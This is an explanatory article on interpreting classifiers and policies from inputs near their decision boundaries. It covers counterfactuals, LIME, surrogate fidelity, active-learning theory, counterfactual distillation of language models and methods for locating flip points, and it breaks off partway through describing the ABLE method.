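# Explaining classifiers and policies from the inputs where their decisions change

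## What is a decision boundary, and how can it explain a model?

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "accept" or "refuse" for a loan application. Inputs that receive the same class form regions, and the border between two regions is a decision boundary, where the classifier's output switches from one class to another. Many classifiers, especially neural networks, have far too many internal parameters for anyone to work out the rule by reading them. But many explanation methods only require giving the model inputs and seeing which classes it returns. Some of these methods search for inputs on or near the decision boundary, label each one with the model's output, and fit a simple, readable rule to the results.

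A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that maps an agent's state to an action. If we treat the actions as classes, a policy has decision boundaries too. For example, a program that drives a car in a racing game takes position and speed as input and outputs "brake" or "accelerate". On the approach to a given bend, there may be a speed at which its output switches from one action to the other.

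### A loan rule with two inputs

Suppose a bank's classifier takes in an applicant's annual income and total debt, and accepts when

income − 2 × debt ≥ 30,000.

On a chart with income along one axis and debt along the other, the decision boundary is a straight line. It passes through an income of 30,000 with no debt, 40,000 with a debt of 5,000, and 50,000 with a debt of 10,000. Everyone on the line or on its high-income side gets a loan.

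Ana earns 18,000 and owes 12,000. Her score is −6,000, which is 36,000 short and well inside the refusal region. Ben earns 39,800 and owes 5,000. The bank refuses him too, but his score is 29,800, and the bank would accept him if he earned 200 more. Strictly, a boundary point is an input on the decision boundary, but in practice the term includes inputs very close to it, such as Ben's application.

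An outsider who knows that the bank compares income minus twice debt with a threshold, but doesn't know the threshold, can learn more from Ben's refusal than from Ana's. Ana's refusal shows only that the threshold is above −6,000, which the outsider would have expected anyway. Ben's shows that it is above 29,800. If the outsider resubmits Ben's application with 200 more income and the bank accepts it, the threshold must be between 29,800 and 30,000. Ben's case also helps if the outsider doesn't know how the bank weighs income against debt. Cutting his debt by 100 flips the decision just as adding 200 to his income does, so a unit of debt counts twice as much as a unit of income. Changes of that size to Ana's application would not reveal this, because she would still be refused.

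A query consists of giving the model a chosen input and recording its output, as the outsider did with Ben's altered application. The recorded output is that input's label. When a model has two input variables and a straight boundary, a handful of queries is enough to locate the boundary. Real models may have hundreds of variables and a boundary that bends, so no one can draw it and an explanation can cover only some part or aspect of it.

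### "What would change this decision?"

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that receives a different decision, ideally with the smallest change that suffices. Ben's application with 200 more in income is a counterfactual explanation of his refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant can use this information without knowing how the model works internally.

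For a classifier f and a measure of distance d, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, write the counterfactual for an input x as the closest point x′ with a different label:

x′ = argmin d(x, x′), over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The closest point on the other side lies at the boundary, so an ideal counterfactual is always a boundary point. Which boundary point it is depends on the distance measure d, which the classifier does not determine. By straight-line distance, Ben's nearest acceptance combines 40 more in income with 80 less in debt. If we add up the absolute changes instead, the smallest change is to cut debt by 100 and leave income alone. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each absolute change by the typical spread of that feature in the data before adding them up, which tends to leave most features untouched.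 If incomes among the bank's customers vary three times as widely as debts, the smallest change by that measure is to add 200 to income.

A counterfactual describes a change to the model's inputs, but advice about what to do also requires facts about the world. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) illustrates this with a lender that requires salary plus five times the bank balance to reach 225,000. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 has two obvious counterfactuals, a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But if people in that position save 30 percent of what they earn, a raise to 85,000 also adds 3,000 to the balance, which is enough to reach the threshold.

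### "How does the model behave around here?"

A single flipped decision isn't enough to show how the bank treats income and debt in general, or even for people like Ben. The usual tool for this is a surrogate, a simple, readable model fitted to imitate a complex one. A global surrogate imitates the complex model everywhere. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried neural networks to grow small decision trees that classify as the networks do. A local surrogate imitates the model only near one input, where a much simpler form may be good enough.

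The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025. LIME's basic procedure has four steps.

1. Perturb the input. Make many altered copies of it, by deleting random words from a text, greying out patches of an image or changing the numbers in a row of a table.
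2. Query the model on every copy and record the output, normally the probability of the class in question.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The usual weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the copy z to the original and the width σ sets how fast the weight falls away.
4. Fit a linear model g to the weighted copies by making the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible, with a cap on the number of features g may use.

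The coefficients of g are the explanation. If we run this on altered copies of Ben's application, with only 1 for accept and 0 for refuse as the output, income gets a positive coefficient and debt gets a negative one about twice as large, which matches how the bank actually weighs them. If we run it on copies of Ana's application that all stay inside the refusal region, every label is the same and both coefficients are zero. This happens in practice when an online textbook chapter, *LIME*, applies the method to a spam filter for YouTube comments. For the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy", every weight is zero because the filter's class stays the same whichever word we remove.

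For tables of numbers, LIME's standard software avoids the difficulty by drawing samples from the whole spread of the training data and using the weights to make the result local. The chapter calls this problematic, but acknowledges that it makes some samples more likely to fall on the other side of the boundary. LIME therefore relies on some samples crossing the boundary, even though it never searches for it.

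LIME can reveal flaws that ordinary testing misses. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on unseen posts. One of its decisions was based partly on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. A classifier that relies on such words would be of little use on text from other sources.

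The person running the method decides how far "around here" extends. Wachter and colleagues compare this to a driver asking which way is north, where the best answer depends on how far the driver means to go. When they fit straight lines to a curve around the same point, using ranges of different widths, some lines slope up and others slope down. In LIME, the width σ controls the size of the range. Its default for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, but according to the textbook chapter, there is no apparent reason for this value.

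People often confuse the question of why a model made a decision with the question of what would change it. In the review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a mortgage applicant wonders why the bank turned her down and what she could do differently. A counterfactual answers the second question, and feature weights can be a poor guide to it. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, 2020) shows that a feature with a large weight may have no effect on the decision. For example, an applicant to our bank has an income of 100,000 and a debt of 10,000. Her debt lowers her score by 20,000, and a linear model fitted to the score would give debt its full weight, but the bank would accept her with no debt or with three times as much.

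Wachter and colleagues give a numerical example of the same mismatch, in which they look for the input that lowers the score on their curve to −10. The line that fits the curve exactly at the starting point gives −2.5, where the true score is 91.5, while a direct search for a counterfactual finds 2.15. They add that the counterfactual would not help someone who wants the local slope. I would make a stronger claim about Ben, who can know that 200 more in income is enough and still have no idea whether the bank considers debt.

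### Fidelity, accuracy and faithfulness

A surrogate's accuracy is how often it gives the correct answer, while its fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the original model on a stated set of inputs. Craven and Shavlik measured both on held-out examples, using trees extracted from neural networks. On heart-disease records, the network was right 84.5 percent of the time and the tree 81.8 percent, and the two agreed on 94.1 percent of cases. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree was right 87.6 percent of the time but agreed with the network on only 85.7 percent.

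Fidelity matters more than accuracy for an explanation. If the bank wrongly refuses a sound applicant, a surrogate that accepts her is more accurate but describes the bank's decisions less faithfully. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) also measure the two separately in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They rebuild predictions from an explanation and compare them with both the true outcomes and the model's own output.

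The "stated set of inputs" in the definition matters a good deal. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that an explanation of an animal recogniser could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. For local surrogates, *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) measures agreement inside a ball around the input being explained and calls this local fidelity. A surrogate for our bank that accepts everyone earning over 40,000 might agree with the bank on most customers but disagree on a large share of those near the line.

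Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model does, whether or not the model is right. A surrogate can have high fidelity, meaning that it closely matches the model's predictions, without being faithful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a surrogate that uses race could match most of the predictions while describing a computation the model never performs. *How do I fool you?* (2019) extends the point to perfect fidelity. When features are correlated, even a surrogate that always agrees with the model may use entirely different features. This agreement is on data that keep the correlation, but queries can break the correlation and reveal the difference. For example, changing only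 the recorded race while holding age and criminal history fixed changes the surrogate's prediction but not the model's.

Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems, warns that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Faithfulness remains hard to measure. Researchers assess it through proxies, and according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their conclusions can vary by task and model. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and found that some established quality metrics gave the damaged versions higher scores than the intact ones. Fidelity, by contrast, can be counted on a stated set of inputs.

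### Which inputs, and whose labels

Any method that explains a model from labelled inputs must choose which inputs to use and who labels them. Labelling Ana's application takes one query, and so does labelling Ben's. LIME scatters its queries and weights them afterwards. One of its known faults, according to Knab and colleagues, is that its samples can fail to represent the local decision boundary. Other methods find the boundary first and query inputs near it, because labelling an input close to the boundary can rule out more candidate rules than labelling one far from it.

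Ribeiro et al. and Laugel et al. both take the labels from the model under study. A person could supply them instead, or one could assign them at random to check whether they matter. Suppose a loan officer reads Ben's file and marks it "accept". The officer may well be right about Ben, but a surrogate fitted to that label would wrongly place the bank's threshold below 29,800.

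## Why does a label near the boundary tell more than a label elsewhere?

Suppose a classifier accepts every number between 0 and 1 that reaches an unknown threshold and refuses the rest. Bisection searches for the threshold by always querying the midpoint of the range where it could still lie. If the threshold is 0.62, the query at 0.5 returns "refuse", which leaves the range from 0.5 to 1. The query at 0.75 returns "accept", which leaves 0.5 to 0.75. Every answer halves the range, so ten answers shrink it to 1/1024, a little under 0.001. The queries close in on the threshold, from 0.12 away at the first to about 0.0001 away at the tenth.

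Random inputs locate the threshold far more slowly. After n of them, the threshold lies between the highest refused number and the lowest accepted one, a gap that is on average about 2/n wide. Narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 labels, but the two on either side of the gap imply all the others, since a model that refuses 0.6 must also refuse 0.1.

A label is therefore informative when the labels already collected don't determine it. At the start, this can be true far from the boundary, so the query at 0.5 is useful even if the threshold turns out to be 0.9. But as more labels are collected, the range of inputs with undetermined labels shrinks around the boundary, so later queries have to be close to it to be useful.

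### From one threshold to many dimensions

Bisection is the simplest case of active labelling, which means using the labels already obtained to choose the next input to label. The theory of active learning is concerned with how many labels are needed to find a rule that disagrees with the true one on at most a fraction ε of inputs. When the true rule is a model we want to explain, a small ε means high fidelity. For a threshold, the number of labels is proportional to 1/ε with random inputs and to log(1/ε) with bisection, as Dasgupta explains in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*.

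A similar reduction in labels is possible in many dimensions, at least when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the boundary is flat and passes through the centre. For an error of ε in d dimensions, random labelling then needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε, while active labelling needs at most about d × log(d/ε). With ten dimensions and an error of 0.001, that is 10,000 labels against about 130, ignoring constant factors. One family of algorithms achieves this by requesting labels only for inputs in a band around its current best guess at the boundary and narrowing the band in each round.

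A seemingly minor change can remove this saving. Dasgupta puts the inputs on a circle and allows the boundary to be any straight line, not just one through the centre. One candidate rule accepts every input. Each of the others rejects only a short arc containing a share ε of the inputs, and no two arcs overlap. An "accept" label therefore rules out only one arc. With ε at 0.001 there are 1,000 arcs, and we have to query about half of them for an even chance of finding the right one. This is true of any strategy, so active labelling is hardly better than random labelling here.

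The hard part is finding an input that gets the rarer decision. Once we have one accepted and one refused input on the circle, bisection quickly locates both ends of the refused arc. If a bank refuses half of its applicants, a few random queries are enough to find one of each. If it refuses one in 1,000, finding the first refusal takes about 1,000 random queries, and locating the boundary then takes a few dozen more.

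Someone who can query a model on any input can avoid the problem in the circle example. A straight line divides the whole plane in two, so the model will refuse about half of the inputs far outside the circle, and a few queries there will find a refusal. Dasgupta uses a similar method, mixing a small number of unusual inputs into the data, to bring the number of queries back down to log(1/ε). This doesn't help if the refused region is a small closed patch, and the model's behavior on invented inputs may be a poor guide to its behavior on ordinary ones.

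The circle is also a worst case. Dasgupta's earlier paper, *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, shows that for m points on a circle, some straight lines cannot be identified without all m labels, but a rule picked at random from the possible ones takes only about log m labels on average. The paper also analyses a generalisation of bisection that always queries the input that divides the remaining candidate rules most evenly. With N equally likely candidates, this strategy needs on average at most 4 ln N times as many labels as the best possible strategy. Sometimes even the best strategy needs many labels. If the rule can accept any set of d inputs out of m, every strategy needs at least m/8 labels on average.

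Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman caution that such negative results count the labels needed to confirm that a rule is good as well as those needed to find it. After ten acceptances on the circle, a learner might guess that the model accepts everything. The guess would be right to within 0.001, but confirming it would take hundreds more labels. Balcan and colleagues prove that active learning helps in the limit in many cases where researchers had believed it did not. For explanations, though, the count that includes confirmation seems more relevant, because people who rely on an explanation need some assurance that it is right.

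### The Fisher-information argument

Everything so far treats a label as certain. A separate argument for boundary points comes from statistics and concerns labels that are partly random. In logistic regression, the probability of the label "accept" for an input x is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x)),

where w·x is a weighted sum of the features, one of which is always 1 so that the boundary need not pass through the origin. The boundary is where w·x = 0 and p = 0.5. Suppose we see only labels drawn with these probabilities and want to estimate the weights w. Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the observed labels responds to a change in the weights. With a large sample, more information means a smaller error in the estimate.

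The information in one label takes two steps to derive. If we write y = 1 for "accept" and y = 0 for "refuse", a small change in w changes the logarithm of the label's probability at the rate (y − p)x. Multiplying this vector by its own transpose and averaging over the two possible labels gives

p(1 − p) × x xᵀ,

because the average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p). The matrix x xᵀ, the outer product of x with itself, records which combinations of weights the label bears on. The factor in front is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Other things being equal, it takes 25 labels from inputs that the model accepts with 99 percent probability to match one label from the boundary. An acceptance that we were 99 percent sure of changes our estimate very little.

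However, labels on the boundary carry no information about how steeply confidence changes. Doubling every weight leaves the boundary where it was but makes p rise twice as fast as we cross it. On the boundary, w·x = 0, so p is 0.5 whatever the scale of the weights, and the information a label carries about that scale, p(1 − p)(w·x)², is zero.

Statisticians who plan experiments have worked out the best compromise. A D-optimal design chooses the inputs that maximise the determinant of the total information matrix, which makes the joint region of uncertainty for the weights as small as possible. For one variable and two query points x₁ and x₂, Cui (2022), in *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies*, shows that the determinant is proportional to

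p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) × (x₁ − x₂)².

If both points are on the boundary, they coincide and the product is zero. If they are far apart, the factors p(1 − p) shrink towards zero. The product is largest at w·x = ±1.5434, where p is 0.176 at one point and 0.824 at the other. By the same formula, reaching the same joint precision with labels split between points at p = 0.475 and p = 0.525 takes about nine times as many labels.

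The best points to label depend on the slope, which is one of the things we are trying to find out. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, calculate how much efficiency a wrong guess loses. For a slope of 0.5, the best points are x = ±3.09. If the slope is really 2, the model almost always gives the same answer at each of these points, and the design is only 5.7 percent as efficient as the best one for that slope. They suggest starting from a rough estimate and revising the design as labels come in.

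With two variables, the boundary is a line rather than a point, and labels far apart on it help to fix its direction. In one of Atkinson and Woods's examples, the inputs fill a square and the boundary runs along its diagonal. The optimal design places 59 percent of the labels at the two corners at the ends of the boundary and the rest at the other two corners, where p is 0.12 and 0.88. When they change the offset so that the boundary moves away from the diagonal, all the best points lie off the boundary, at p = 0.19 and p = 0.81.

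How much of this carries over to explaining a model depends on what the model returns. If it always returns the same class for the same input, the labels carry no information about steepness, and the bisection argument applies. If it returns p, then ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x is a linear equation in the weights, so d + 1 suitable queries recover a logistic regression on d features exactly, and they need not be near the boundary. The Fisher-information argument in this form applies only when the output is a random draw.

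The argument also relies on large samples. Nandy (2020) looked for the two-point design that minimises the sum of the variances, which is a different criterion from the determinant. With 100 observations, the theoretically best design was only half as efficient as the best one found numerically. Park simulated D-optimal designs of up to 32 observations and found them prone to separation, where some boundary divides the observed labels perfectly. The fitted steepness then grows without limit, so no best estimate exists.

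### Distilling language models with counterfactual examples

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, apply these ideas to distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". They replace half of a very small training set with counterfactuals of the other half. To make each counterfactual, they prompt GPT-4o to change a text as little as possible so that its label flips, then check that the teacher's prediction flips too. They train the student on the labels and the teacher's probabilities, presenting each text together with its counterfactual.

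They first illustrate the method on two-dimensional points that form two interlocking crescents. One student trains on 20 random points, and another trains on ten points and their ten counterfactuals. In the plots, the second student's boundary follows the teacher's more closely. They then offer two theorems as motivation.

Theorem 1 is the Fisher-information argument. It assumes that the teacher and the student are logistic regressions of the same size and that the teacher's probabilities generate the labels. It also assumes that counterfactuals lie on the boundary, that ordinary examples lie far from it, and that the average of x xᵀ is about the same for both. Under these assumptions, the student's weights are closer to the teacher's, in expected squared error, when half of the examples are counterfactuals.

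The assumption about x xᵀ is hard to reconcile with the placement of the counterfactuals. If the two averages of x xᵀ were equal, the averages of (w·x)² would be equal too, but (w·x)² is close to zero for points on the boundary and large for points far from it. This undermines the proof, which needs the mixed dataset to be more informative about every combination of weights. Replacing half of the ordinary examples with exact boundary points halves the information about steepness. The mixed dataset may still give the better estimate overall if the gain in locating the boundary outweighs that loss, but the theorem doesn't establish when it does.

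Theorem 2 does not assume linear models. It assumes that each example is within a distance a of its counterfactual, and that the student reproduces the teacher's output exactly on both. The line between the two texts, treated as points in the model's input space, must then cross both the teacher's boundary and the student's, so the two crossings are at most a apart. If every point on either boundary is also within a distance b of some crossing, then no point on one boundary is farther than a + b from the other. The proof is sound, but the last condition is a strong assumption because it rules out a student with an extra stretch of boundary that no pair covers.

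Theorem 2 seems to fit the experiments better than Theorem 1. Hamman and colleagues give the example pair "I loved the movie" and "I hated the movie". A sentiment classifier would presumably be confident about both, so neither would be near p = 0.5, although the boundary lies somewhere between them. The researchers acknowledge that prompting a language model does not guarantee the closest counterfactual.

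The experiments cover six sets of short texts: product reviews (Amazon Polarity), grammatical and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA), full film reviews (IMDB), film review snippets (SST2), restaurant reviews (Yelp) and tweets (Sentiment140). The training sets contain 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 512 texts, and each result is the average of five runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a student with 44 million parameters and a teacher with 100 million, both from the DeBERTa-v3 family. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary distillation and the second is for the version with counterfactuals.

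| Dataset | 8 texts | 64 texts | 512 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity | 67.1 / 75.8 | 78.9 / 81.2 | 84.6 / 86.0 |
| CoLA | 69.3 / 73.9 | 74.7 / 76.9 | 77.1 / 79.1 |
| IMDB | 71.4 / 83.5 | 89.6 / 89.9 | 91.7 / 91.3 |
| SST2 | 61.7 / 71.9 | 82.0 / 82.7 | 89.9 / 89.2 |
| Yelp | 71.4 / 74.0 | 87.8 / 87.4 | 91.6 / 91.3 |
| Sentiment140 | 58.0 / 62.9 | 69.0 / 75.4 | 80.2 / 78.4 |

Averaged over the six datasets, the gain from counterfactuals is 7.2 points with 8 texts, 1.9 points with 64 and almost nothing with 512, where four of the six results are slightly worse. Results from the smallest samples also vary a lot between runs. On Yelp with 8 texts, the standard deviation with counterfactuals is 9.4 points, which is larger than the gain of 2.6 points.

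Other models show a similar pattern. With 8 film reviews from IMDB, counterfactuals raised the accuracy of a 22-million-parameter student from 74.3 to 89.3 percent, and that of a Qwen2.5 student from 67.8 to 80.0 percent. On CoLA, the Qwen2.5 student gained almost nothing with 8 texts but 6.0 points with 128. When data was scarce, counterfactuals also mostly improved two more elaborate distillation methods, which match the models' internal activations as well.

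The gains depend heavily on the teacher's probabilities. When Hamman and colleagues trained on the labels alone, accuracy fell substantially and the advantage of counterfactuals shrank. When they replaced the probabilities with random values, accuracy fell sharply.

The results have two gaps as evidence about explanation. They measure the student's accuracy rather than its fidelity to the teacher, and they compare counterfactuals with ordinary texts, which differ in more than their distance from the boundary. GPT-4o wrote the counterfactuals, and each one differs from its partner in only a few words, which may help the student learn which words matter even if neither text is near the boundary. A control group of rewritten texts that stay far from the boundary would help separate these effects.

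### Curved boundaries in many dimensions

These results don't guarantee that a few boundary points are enough to determine a curved boundary in a space with many dimensions. The boundary of a region in d dimensions has d − 1 dimensions, and Theorem 2 requires crossings all over it. Even for a flat boundary in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, it takes at least 300 million pairs to put every boundary point within 0.1 of a crossing. The inputs to a language model have thousands of dimensions, and the experiments use at most 256 pairs.

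In *Faster Rates in Regression Via Active Learning*, Castro, Willett and Nowak (2005) derive the best rates that any method can guarantee when the boundary may have almost any shape. With n labels, the error falls in proportion to n^(−1/d) for random inputs and n^(−1/(d−1)) for actively chosen ones, so active labelling in effect removes one dimension from the problem. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 in two dimensions takes 10,000 random labels or 100 chosen ones. In ten dimensions it takes 10²⁰ random labels or 10¹⁸ chosen ones, which is still 100 times fewer, but neither number is feasible.

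Smoother boundaries take fewer labels to learn. Under the formulas in Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, the counts fall to 10⁸ and 10⁶ for a ten-dimensional boundary with roughly three well-behaved derivatives. Local surrogates have a further advantage, because a small enough piece of a smooth boundary is nearly flat. If it is flat enough for a linear rule, something closer to the 130 labels of the sphere example may be enough, though only for that piece.

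Castro and Nowak also show how much the advantage of active labelling depends on reliable labels. If the probability of a label passes gradually through one half, labels near the boundary are almost coin flips, and bisection can no longer rely on a single label at each step. For a threshold on a line, reaching an error of 0.001 then takes around 1,000 active labels or about 32,000 random ones, compared with ten for bisection with reliable labels. The advantage of active labelling shrinks as the crossing gets flatter, until it disappears. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* shows that when the rule can have almost any shape, small differences in the assumptions about noise decide whether any saving is possible. A model that always returns the same class for the same input belongs to the favourable case, which Castro and Nowak call restrictive for practical applications,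 where labels usually come from people.

The advantage also depends on imitating the model's decisions rather than its scores. A decision changes only at the boundary, so it makes sense to concentrate queries there. Castro, Willett and Nowak prove that active methods cannot converge at a faster rate than passive ones when the function varies smoothly everywhere. LIME normally fits the probability of a class, and where that probability changes smoothly, their theory gives no reason to concentrate queries at the boundary.

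## How do methods find the inputs where a decision changes, and does fitting there help?

To fit a surrogate at the decision boundary, we first have to find the boundary. The search takes few queries if we already have one example of each decision, and access to the model's internals also makes it much easier. Without either, it can take a million queries.

### Bisecting the line between two examples

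Our bank accepts Carla, who earns 60,000 and owes 4,000, and refuses Ana, who earns 18,000 and owes 12,000. The decision must change somewhere on the straight line between their applications. We can find the change by bisection, repeatedly halving the line and keeping the half whose ends get different decisions.

| Query | Income | Debt | Income − 2 × debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,000 | 8,000 | 23,000 | refuse |
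| 2 | 49,500 | 6,000 | 37,500 | accept |
| 3 | 44,250 | 7,000 | 30,250 | accept |
| 4 | 41,625 | 7,500 | 26,625 | refuse |

After ten queries we have two applications that differ by about 41 in income and 8 in debt, one on each side of the boundary. The line between them crosses the boundary at an income of about 44,070 and a debt of about 7,030.

This boundary point isn't the one nearest to Ana. It is about 26,500 away from her by straight-line distance, while an income of 30,000 with no debt is only about 17,000 away. An even nearer boundary point has a debt of −2,400, which is impossible. So a search for the nearest boundary point also needs constraints on which inputs can exist.

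The crossing we find depends on which input is at the other end of the line. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) therefore bisects towards each of the k closest training examples of the opposite class and keeps the nearest crossing. In the main experiments k is 1,000, so at ten queries per line the search takes about 10,000 queries. This number hardly depends on the number of features, because each search runs along a single line. But the method needs the training data, which an outsider may not have.

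Bisection also works only if any crossing will do. If a line crosses the boundary three times, bisection finds one of the crossings, not necessarily the nearest. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a network to tell photographs of ships from photographs of planes and plotted its output along lines between images. Most lines crossed the boundary once or not at all, but some crossed several times, more often when the images were new to the network. Of the lines between two correctly classified ships, 11 percent left the "ship" region and came back.

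### Using the nearest training example of the other class

Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018), in *LEAFAGE*, skip the search. They label the training set with the model's output and, among the examples with the other label, find the one closest to the input. They assume that this example lies near the boundary, and fit a linear surrogate to the training examples nearest to it, taking ten times as many from each class as there are features. For our bank, with two features, that would be 20 accepted and 20 refused customers.

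Once the training set has its labels, this method needs no further queries, and the surrogate's data are all real examples. But it locates the boundary less precisely. If the accepted customer nearest to Ana earns 45,000 and has no debt, the centre is 15,000 past the threshold. In a dataset with many features and few examples, the nearest example of the other class may be far from any boundary.

### Searching outward from the input

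*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) introduces Growing Spheres, an algorithm for an outsider who has only one input and the ability to query the model.

1. Query the model on n random points in a small ball around the input.
2. If any of them gets a different label, halve the radius and try again, until all the labels in the ball match. This guards against missing a nearer stretch of boundary.
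3. Query n random points in a thin shell outside the ball, then in the next shell, and so on, until a label flips.
4. Keep the flipped point that is closest to the input.
5. Restore its features to their original values one at a time, starting with the smallest change, and stop before the label flips back.

The last step makes the result easier to read as a counterfactual explanation. Laugel and colleagues applied the algorithm to a model that used 58 features to predict whether a news article would get more than 1,400 shares. For 80 percent of the articles, changing nine features or fewer was enough to flip the prediction. The model predicted that one article, "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders", would be unpopular. That prediction flipped when the least-shared article that the piece linked to was given 2,016 more shares and the most-shared article for each of its keywords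 was given 913 more.

Growing Spheres requires almost no assumptions about the model, but it needs many queries. In these experiments, it sampled n = 10,000 points per shell, and the first ball had a radius of 0.001. At those settings, reaching a boundary 0.1 away takes about 100 shells, or a million queries. Thicker shells would need fewer queries but locate the boundary less precisely.

More features make the search worse, because nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to the shortest route. Laugel and colleagues also ran the algorithm on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. If the boundary were flat, even the best of a million random directions in 784 dimensions would typically reach it at nearly six times the shortest distance. The fifth step can remove some of the excess distance, but it doesn't guarantee finding the nearest point.

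Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, needed a search that uses fewer queries. In their system, a bank proves cryptographically that it computed an explanation correctly, without revealing its model, and every query adds to the proof. Their method, BorderLIME, picks at most five random directions and walks along each in equal steps until the label flips or it has taken 250 steps, so it makes at most 1,250 queries. It then runs LIME at the nearest flipped point it found instead of at the original input. However, with 20 features and a flat boundary, the best of five random directions typically leads to a point about four times as far away as the nearest point on the boundary.

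### Solving for the nearest flip point

Someone who has the network itself, and not just its answers, can calculate how fast the output changes with each feature. These rates make up the gradient, which shows the direction in which the output changes fastest. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, use gradients to search for the nearest boundary point, which they call the closest flip point. If z is the network's probability for one of two classes, the closest flip point x̂ to an input x is the solution to

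minimise ‖x̂ − x‖, subject to z(x̂) = 1/2.

With more than two classes, the two being compared must have equal scores, and every other class must score lower. Further constraints can keep features within their possible ranges, which would rule out Ana's negative debt. They can also require exactly one value for a category such as occupation.

Standard optimisation software can often solve this directly, starting from x. It can have difficulty when the gradient is close to zero, as may happen far from a boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary therefore begin with an altered network, smoothing its internal functions and shifting the offsets in its last layer so that x itself is a flip point. They then change the network back to its original form in up to ten stages, solving the problem again at each stage from the previous flip point.

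This took under a second per input on a 2017 laptop for images and medical records, and about five seconds for census records, which mix numbers with categories. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) estimates that the computation is a constant multiple of that needed to run the model once on the same input, so a computer that can run a model should also be able to find its flip points.

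For one person in the census records with an income above 50,000 dollars, the closest flip point lowered the working week from 60 hours to 59.8 and made small changes to capital gains and losses. It also changed the person's employer from private to state government, their type of marriage, and their race. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary say that the influence of race should be questioned. The distance to such a point depends partly on how the researcher scales a change of category against a change in hours.

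The solution is not guaranteed to be the closest flip point, because the problem can have many local minima. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared several solvers on the network for ships and planes, and they almost always ended at the same point. In fewer than 5 percent of cases, one type of solver found a closer point.

They also tested two shortcuts. The first estimates the distance to the boundary from the output and gradient at the input, assuming the output changes at a constant rate. It often greatly underestimated the distance, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. The second follows the direction of the gradient until the label flips. On average it reached the boundary at 1.06 times the distance of the closest flip point, although for 7 percent of images it left the range of valid images first. Its direction often differed considerably from the direction to the closest flip point, especially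 for images far from the boundary, and the direction determines which features appear in the explanation.

Flip points also provide some direct evidence that examples near the boundary are informative. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a new network on only the 9,463 images of handwritten digits closest to their flip points. It classified 97.9 percent of unseen digits correctly. Networks trained on random sets of the same size averaged 96.2 percent, and one trained on the images farthest from their flip points reached 90.6 percent. These networks learned from the digits' correct labels, so the results measure accuracy, not fidelity.

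### Building pairs that bracket the boundary

An adversarial attack is an algorithm that looks for a small change to an input that changes the model's output. Security researchers developed such attacks to expose weaknesses in classifiers. *ABLE* (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation; Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses them to collect boundary points for a local surrogate. The method has four steps.

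1. Make 150 noisy copies of the input, each at most 0.2 away from it after standardising the features.
2. Attack each copy until its label flips.
3. Attack the flipped point until its label flips back.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the resulting 300 points, using the model's labels.

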